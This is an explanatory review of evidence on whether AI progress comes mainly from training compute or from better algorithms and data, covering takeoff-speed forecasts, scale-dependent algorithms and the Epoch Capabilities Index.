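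Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson found a much larger role for compute in a 2026 study of whether leading developers have a "secret sauce". They compared benchmark performance with training compute for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, controlling for release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance, which suggests that the leading companies got there largely by spending more on compute. Below the frontier, developers' own techniques and the field's shared progress mattered much more, and a single company could release two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. The study examined why some models perform better than others, which is a somewhat different question from what has improved models over time.

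### Moore's law and researchers

Some economists include the people who do the research. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treated AI research as an industry that uses computers and researchers to produce new knowledge. They used a standard formula from economics:

Y = A K<sup>α</sup> L<sup>1−α</sup>

Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is productivity. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to computing power. Under textbook assumptions about competition, α equals the share of an industry's income that does not go to its workers. In American research and development that share is about 20%, so α is set to 0.20.

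Computing power has doubled about every two years, but AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten. An α of 0.20 would explain the difference, because output would then double once for every five doublings of computing power, which take about ten years.

Scores on AI tests have grown faster than Douglas and Verstyuk's formula predicts if AI's share of the world's computing power is constant. Their index of scores, built from 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, doubled every two and a half to three years. They attribute the difference to growth in AI's share of computing power. Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to that share, grew from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. The training compute of notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. If the compute available to AI researchers grew as fast as training compute, the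 formula predicts that output doubles every two and a half years, close to the index's growth.

They conclude that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is "the dominant factor driving progress in AI". This only partly vindicates Moravec, because the formula also gives people a large role. Ten times the computing power raises output by a factor of 1.6, while ten times the researchers would raise it by 6.3. Compute dominates only because it has grown so much faster than the number of researchers. The value of α, 0.20, comes from payroll statistics, so the close fit shows that this value is compatible with the history of AI but doesn't rule out others. Because the formula counts new algorithms as part of the output, it cannot divide a model's improvement between compute and algorithms. It does support the broader claim that cheap computing has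 driven the field as a whole.

### Better data or better models?

None of these estimates separates the effect of data from that of model design and training methods. Patel and Han (2026) separated them experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published method for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The earliest method was GPT-2's. The latest was OLMo-2's, which used a different optimizer, different initial weights and many other changes. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to select the text most likely to help a model.

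Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and text from different years, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP each. They could not compare losses across models trained on different kinds of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

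The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so multiplying the gains is reasonable and gives about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. A threefold yearly gain would have come to 729-fold over the same period.

The experiment is unusually clean, but the models were tiny: GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han suspect that good data matters more to a small model, which has little capacity to waste, than to a large one, which can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. A developer who filters hard also has less text left and must repeat it many times, which eventually does more harm than lower average quality would. They expect small experiments to understate the benefit of better model design, because much of the work on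 architecture and stability has gone into making very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. That work does not help a run small enough to have succeeded anyway. So the finding that data beat model design by about three to one may not hold for a leading model. It does show that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for something that may consist largely of choosing better text.

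### Kaplan's claim

The strongest statement against the historical claim has come from Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, disclosed the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. AI companies normally keep these losses secret. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote in it that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He and Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took much less.

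Anthropic's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is surprisingly small. If training compute had grown 4.5-fold every year from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, a leading model in 2026 would need about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or 25 times as much. Anthropic's figure implies growth of only about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, compute accounts for slightly less than half of the progress even under the older, threefold estimate of efficiency gains, and for 35% under the sixfold estimate.

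Within a day, people were arguing about what the claim covers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that McCandlish had confirmed that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining. This closes the most obvious loophole, which was that a developer could keep pretraining small and use a lot of compute afterwards. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of developers' training runs, replied that "most" allows important exceptions. Anthropic released many models in 2026, and the statement would still be true if the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, as Nesov thought they probably had. He read the claim as mainly about some of the mid-sized Opus models, and lowered his own estimate for those.

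FLOP counts are also hard to compare because operations differ in precision. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. They can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and Nvidia's newest chips can do more than four times as many. Nesov assumed 8-bit training in his earlier estimate for the Opus models, and now thinks 16-bit training is part of the reason the true count was lower. It is also unclear how to count a model that a developer made by further training an earlier one.

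Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing how much compute each model took, but it has not. For now, the claim shows that some models at or near the frontier took far less compute than outsiders thought, but not that the best model of the year did. Kaplan also makes the broader claim that algorithmic progress has dominated. He is in a good position to know, but his claim rests on internal evidence that nobody outside the company can check.

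Taken with the other estimates, Anthropic's disclosure makes the claim that compute contributed more than algorithms and data look dated. The claim was probably true up to about 2023, but between 2023 and 2025 the split was close to even, with a wide margin of error. In 2026, better methods seem to have mattered more than larger training runs for at least one leading developer. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run, as research becomes more productive. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data production use so much of it. So Anthropic has not rejected the broad theory, but its disclosure weakens the version that considers only the size of the final training run.

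### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread in estimates comes from researchers measuring different things. Some measure how much better the best models become for a given amount of compute. Others measure how quickly other developers catch up, by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Catching up is faster, and between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell by roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across scores. Developers who are catching up already know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Even within one dataset, Ho and colleagues' estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they followed the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones.

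Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. The threefold estimate uses pretraining loss, while the sixfold one uses benchmarks, which also reflect changes made after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical pretraining losses, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. An estimate based on loss would show almost no progress between them. Loss can also improve faster than benchmark scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Benchmark scores have not sped up to match.

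Reasoning models make the division harder still. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's findings, rates their arrival as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. Both count as algorithmic progress in estimates based on training compute. But much of a reasoning model's score comes from the compute it uses while answering. The estimates leave that compute out, so some of the gains they attribute to algorithms since late 2024 come from it instead.

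Estimates also differ because they are made at different scales. Some methods save a small proportion of compute in small training runs and a large proportion in large ones, so an experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and a comparison of leading models can give different estimates that are both right. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, and assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

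Even if researchers agreed on all of that, they would not always know what to count as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever larger clusters of ever faster chips busy takes a lot of clever engineering. If a company's chips run at the same fraction of their top speed as last year, an outsider sees only that the company is training bigger models, and credits the whole gain to compute and none to the engineering. Distillation can lead outsiders to make the opposite error and credit algorithms with gains that came from compute. When a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, the small model looks remarkably efficient because its total leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped distilled models from their calculation, but they could do so only where the developer had disclosed the distillation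 or outsiders had guessed it.

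## Do better algorithms themselves depend on compute, and what does that mean for forecasts?

Some estimates attribute half or more of recent AI progress to algorithms. The one good defense of the compute theory against these estimates is that better algorithms may themselves depend on compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that use a lot of compute, and some of the best algorithms help little until developers use them to train large models. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, it would slow whenever hardware progress did, and forecasters could not treat the two as separate trends.

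### Improvements that grow with scale

The best evidence for this reply comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and tried to work out which inventions had produced that gain.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to measure its effect. In a small transformer, they replaced newer components with older ones, including the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the method of marking word order. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from the transformer itself gave an expected 21.7-fold improvement over earlier networks, but the actual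 improvement was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better text, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard network for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory of it. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

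The gap widens because the two networks have different scaling exponents. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C<sup>−p</sup> for the LSTM and as C<sup>−q</sup> for the transformer, with q larger than p. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C<sup>q/p</sup>, so the transformer's advantage grows as

C<sup>q/p</sup> / C = C<sup>(q/p) − 1</sup>

Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that this last exponent is about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's advantage. By contrast, a transformer without the main architectural improvements since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

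The move from Kaplan's way of splitting a budget to Chinchilla's also matters more at large scale, because the two rules give similar answers for small budgets and very different ones for large budgets. Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
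| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

So 88% of the gain they could account for depended on scale. They estimate that for someone training with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period gave about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

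The largest transformer in the experiments behind these figures had only 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain even if the difference in exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured. The experiments did not test the effect of training data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than model design.

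*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson now works, argues that the true share may be higher still. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design that splits a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Two other studies put that gain at 7-fold with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20-fold with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and both found that it grows with compute. The gain from RL probably depends on scale too, since developers cannot reward a model for success if it never succeeds. The gain from filtering data may instead shrink with compute, because one study found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

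Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more and more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. That rise comes from buying more compute, since the developer has invented nothing new. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, assuming it is constant across scales.

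### A new algorithm at last year's scale

This matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of it depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each round of improvement helps produce the next, and progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forecasters estimate r from years in which training compute was growing quickly. If new algorithms looked good partly because developers kept giving them more compute, those estimates will be too high for a world in which compute stops growing.

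Davidson showed how to correct for this in November 2026, using the invented company from the previous section. By the usual calculation its methods became 3.3 times as efficient in a year, but the new model also used three times as much compute. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with its 2026 methods but only the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP it used in 2025. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match this smaller model. The gain is then

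(2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / 10<sup>25</sup> = 2.5

On a logarithmic scale that is about a quarter less than before, and r falls by the same proportion.

Davidson concludes that scale dependence would slow an intelligence explosion only slightly. He guesses that companies compare each model with a recent predecessor, so compute has little time to grow between the two. The bias would be much larger if they compared it with methods from a decade ago.

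Davidson is probably right that the usual objection exaggerates the problem, but reducing r by a quarter could still determine whether it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. A reduction of a quarter would take computer vision below 1 but leave language models above it. Davidson made up the numbers behind that reduction to illustrate the method, and nobody outside the companies knows whether a quarter is the right correction.

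Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new algorithms useful, researchers with much larger computers may find improvements that can't be predicted from progress so far. This possibility is more a reason to distrust extrapolation than to expect faster progress.

One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would also slow algorithmic progress, so it would stay effective for longer without the research restrictions. A plan to keep building larger computers while holding algorithms back would work less well, because researchers could notice the benefit of a scale-dependent idea in a large enough run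 even if they had implemented it badly.

### Can more researchers make up for missing compute?

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company would have vastly more research labour but, at first, no more chips on which to run experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one called the constant elasticity of substitution function:

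F = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits effective research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the one Douglas and Verstyuk used.

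Suppose labour rises a thousandfold, compute stays the same and γ is one half:

| σ | Research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort past a ceiling. An explosion would then require each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement so much easier to find that even a fixed team of humans would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the supply of AI labour grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

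The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. The data cover wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. When σ is high, companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per researcher. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

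Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized training runs that the research compute could support. They did this because a researcher who wants to improve a leading model may need experiments close to its size, and leading models keep growing. The price of a FLOP had fallen, but the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that the inputs are perfect complements.

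The data are not good enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level for every company and every year, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is in the range for complements.

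Scale-dependent algorithms give some support to the frontier version, because an idea that helps only in large models may look unimpressive in a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters. A careful researcher can sometimes see from a series of small experiments that an advantage is growing, and AI researchers with plenty of time might do this well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reasonably argues for directly testing how often this works.

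Compute could also run short outside experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training their successors. A company could have enough for one use and too little for another.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

The best-known attempt to turn all this into a forecast is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It forecasts the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that an organisation could do it at a profit within a year. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson estimated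 that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

The framework assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train AI that matches human professionals at every cognitive task with the methods of 2020. Better algorithms then simply reduce the amount. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three things:

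effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson then estimated how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The estimate draws on comparisons between the brains of more and less able people, and between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Scott Alexander called this reasoning "hand-wavy" in a 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

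He then estimated that human investment alone would raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once the largest training run used a big share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

Feedback loops then change the answer, because more capable AI earns more money, attracts more investment, and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The effect on algorithms could be very large because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer trains a human-level system with 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same hardware to run copies as researchers. If each copy needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, that hardware could run about 100 million of them. He supposes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms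 would by then take 4 million researcher-years, which the copies could supply within a month if they did not get in one another's way or have to wait for experiments.

His full model allows for those delays. Alexander reports that its bottleneck parameter corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, so that tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. The results depend on how much of the process the model includes:

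| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division of distance by speed | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | about 5 |
| Median of simulations with uncertain inputs | about 3 |

The last figure is the main result. About half of the final drop comes from simulations in which human-level AI is fairly easy to train, because the gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be very large in those simulations. The other half comes from the possibility that research on chips and algorithms is easier to automate than the economy as a whole. In the middle 80% of simulations, the transition took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson expected AI far beyond human ability to follow within a year of full automation.

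Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the approach to the whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth, in which companies choose how much to invest and pay extra to expand quickly. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and see the effect on wages and output. It is useful for exploring what a set of assumptions implies, but like those of Davidson's model, its results depend on an assumption about how automation rises with compute.

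### The missing map from compute to tasks

Nobody has measured that relationship. Davidson set the compute requirements for automating 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolated between them. Below 20%, his model's code extends the same curve downwards. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls to less than a tenth of its former value. The model's investment boom, which starts at 6% automation, then arrives about two and a half years earlier. This is odd, because the user has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

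The missing map also makes the forecast hard to check. In 2023 Alexander was already unsure whether AI could do 20% of jobs, and there is still no agreed test for whether or when it passed that mark. The inputs are easier to compare. The estimates of effective compute in the previous section imply growth of 1.1 to 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, roughly 1.6 to 2 times Davidson's starting speed of 0.7. At that pace, AI would cover his four orders of magnitude in three or four years even without feedback. But it is as uncertain as it was in 2023 whether four orders of magnitude separate AI that can do 20% of jobs from AI that can do all of them.

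*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), by Trent Kannegieter, raised five other objections. Good data might run out, and AI-written text might contaminate what remained. Models like those of 2020 might never learn to reason abstractly, however large they were. Automation might add less to economic growth than Davidson assumed, leaving less to invest. Large numbers of researchers might duplicate one another's work, and assuming a harsher penalty for this moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might delay full automation by another 20 months.

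Davidson replied that synthetic data could relieve a data shortage, that investors could put a larger share of the economy into AI even if the economy grew slowly, and that new talent would offset some of the duplication. Another commenter objected that an AI assistant that doubles every researcher's speed does not increase the number of researchers. These replies weaken the case for long delays, but none includes the missing measurements.

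The objection about reasoning has held up worst, since language models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But they did so after developers added large-scale reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, so the critics were right that more compute for 2020 methods was not enough. Davidson's framework counts these additions as better algorithms. That is consistent, but it means almost any successful new method will seem to fit the framework in hindsight.

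Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a deeper objection, that someone may find a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning. AI's abilities would then jump, and forecasts based on compute would miss the jump. Davidson acknowledged that his model leaves out most such jumps, as well as data and delays in putting AI to use. He adjusted his personal probabilities by eye to allow for some of these omissions, but his median stayed at three years.

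Tadepalli has tried to replace the assumed map with something closer to a measurement, at least for AI research. He used the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. He assumed that a system can do every task below that length and none above it. His central estimate is that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans, with a range of 30% to 73%. The estimate is based on 96 tasks whose difficulty may depend on much more than length.

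In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough and to become cheap enough to run in growing numbers. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs combined. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that AI companies hold much of the evidence that could determine this rate, and Davidson has asked them to publish it.

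## Can one number stand for an AI system's general ability?

A single benchmark is a poor scale for forecasting AI ability because models that differ widely in ability can all score about 0% or all score about 100%. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining results from about 40 benchmarks into one score per model.

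The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He explained this with a single underlying ability, which psychologists call *g* and estimate with IQ tests. The ECI is based on the assumption that AI models have a similar underlying ability, which can be estimated from their benchmark scores.

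### How the index works

The formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability and D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α<sub>b</sub>, sets how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as ability rises.

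Chess ratings work in much the same way, with benchmarks in the place of opponents. Two players who have never met can be far apart on the rating list because both have played other people. Suppose that models P and Q have only one benchmark in common:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 82% | 38% | no result |
| Model Q | no result | 73% | 38% |

The scale needs a fixed point, so let the easy test have a difficulty of 0, and let all three slopes be 1. Solving the formula for one unknown at a time gives

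- ability of P = 0 + ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.5
- difficulty of the middle test = 1.5 − ln(0.38/0.62) = 2.0
- ability of Q = 2.0 + ln(0.73/0.27) = 3.0
- difficulty of the hard test = 3.0 − ln(0.38/0.62) = 3.5

Q is 1.5 units ahead of P. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are 95% for Q on the easy test and 12% for P on the hard one.

The weak point is the slope. If the middle test had a slope of 2, the gap between the models would be half as large, and two models' scores on one shared benchmark aren't enough to determine which slope is right. The real index therefore needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with three or fewer results.

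Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Models a few points apart can perform very differently on a hard benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 139 and solved 8% of FrontierMath problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 solved 19%.

Small gaps between leading models' scores mean less than they seem to. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in the summer of 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals nearly half a year's progress at the recent pace. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate this uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point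 on average.

Some of the remaining choices are arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes another problem. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score implies infinite ability unless someone lowers it slightly. In the example above, lowering it to 99.9% instead of 99% would add 2.3 units to a model's ability if that were its only result. A model's other results would reduce this effect, but problems like this will matter more as models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

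### Is there one general ability?

One number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a different method, principal component analysis, to look for a general factor. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive, fairly similar weights to science questions, programming, mathematics and games, much as Spearman's theory would predict. That share may be somewhat too high, because most models lacked scores on some benchmarks and the analysis filled the gaps with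 the scores of similar models.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to computer use and office work, and negative weights to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models still did better on programming benchmarks than their overall ECI would suggest, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had almost closed the gap in mathematics.

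This second dimension is relevant to why the first one exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all.

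The deep world is closer to what the compute theory predicts, because there one general resource would produce general ability. Claude's profile is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics until later. Developers also spend heavily on RL tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skill in one area carried over easily to others.

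The comparison with Spearman is also loose, because he compared people of one period, whereas the ECI compares models released over several years. During those years, developers increased compute, improved their data and added new kinds of training, all at the same time. A psychologist who tested children aged five to fifteen would also find a strong general factor, because older children do better at nearly everything, but this would not show that reading and arithmetic are one skill.

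The choice of tests also makes the factor look stronger. The ECI includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which leaves out rankings based on users' votes between two answers, such as LMArena. Models' order on LMArena differs noticeably from their order on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Epoch AI acknowledges that a system built for one job may also get a low ECI despite being excellent at that job. The index is a good summary of how language models do on the tests people usually give them, but it is a much weaker guide to how they will do on unusual tasks. Epoch AI suggests trying a new test unlike anything in the training data.

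### Has progress sped up?

The main finding from the index is that progress became about twice as fast in 2024. Estimates of this break, and of a later one in Anthropic's models, vary with the data and with the date at which the analyst lets the slope change:

| Index and date of the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, April 2024 | about 8 | about 16 | 1.95 |
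| Epoch AI, arrival of reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's version, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's version, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Epoch AI's estimate compares the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with the best reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Reasoning models started several points above the older trend, and their scores then rose faster.

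Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether other measures showed the same break. It fitted several curves to earlier results and compared how well they predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the logarithm of the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. That may be because developers had not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions, but there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

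An index like this could in principle give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which ability suddenly started to grow twice as fast. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the artificial histories with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a doubling of the growth rate, and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be true. The method would also have missed the 2024 break, because 1.95 is just under its threshold of 2.

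The later break in Anthropic's trend shows how easily a few models can produce a dramatic number. The company calculates its own version of the ECI using some internal benchmarks, so its scores do not match the public ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the company's trend. Starting the new slope at Opus 4.5 makes progress 1.86 times as fast, but starting it one model later makes it more than four times as fast, because the steeper line then covers only two months. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos and was only one point above the old trend. Opus 4.7 is probably a smaller model, so its lower score doesn't rule out faster progress, but a slope of 67 points a year seems to reflect one unusually good model.

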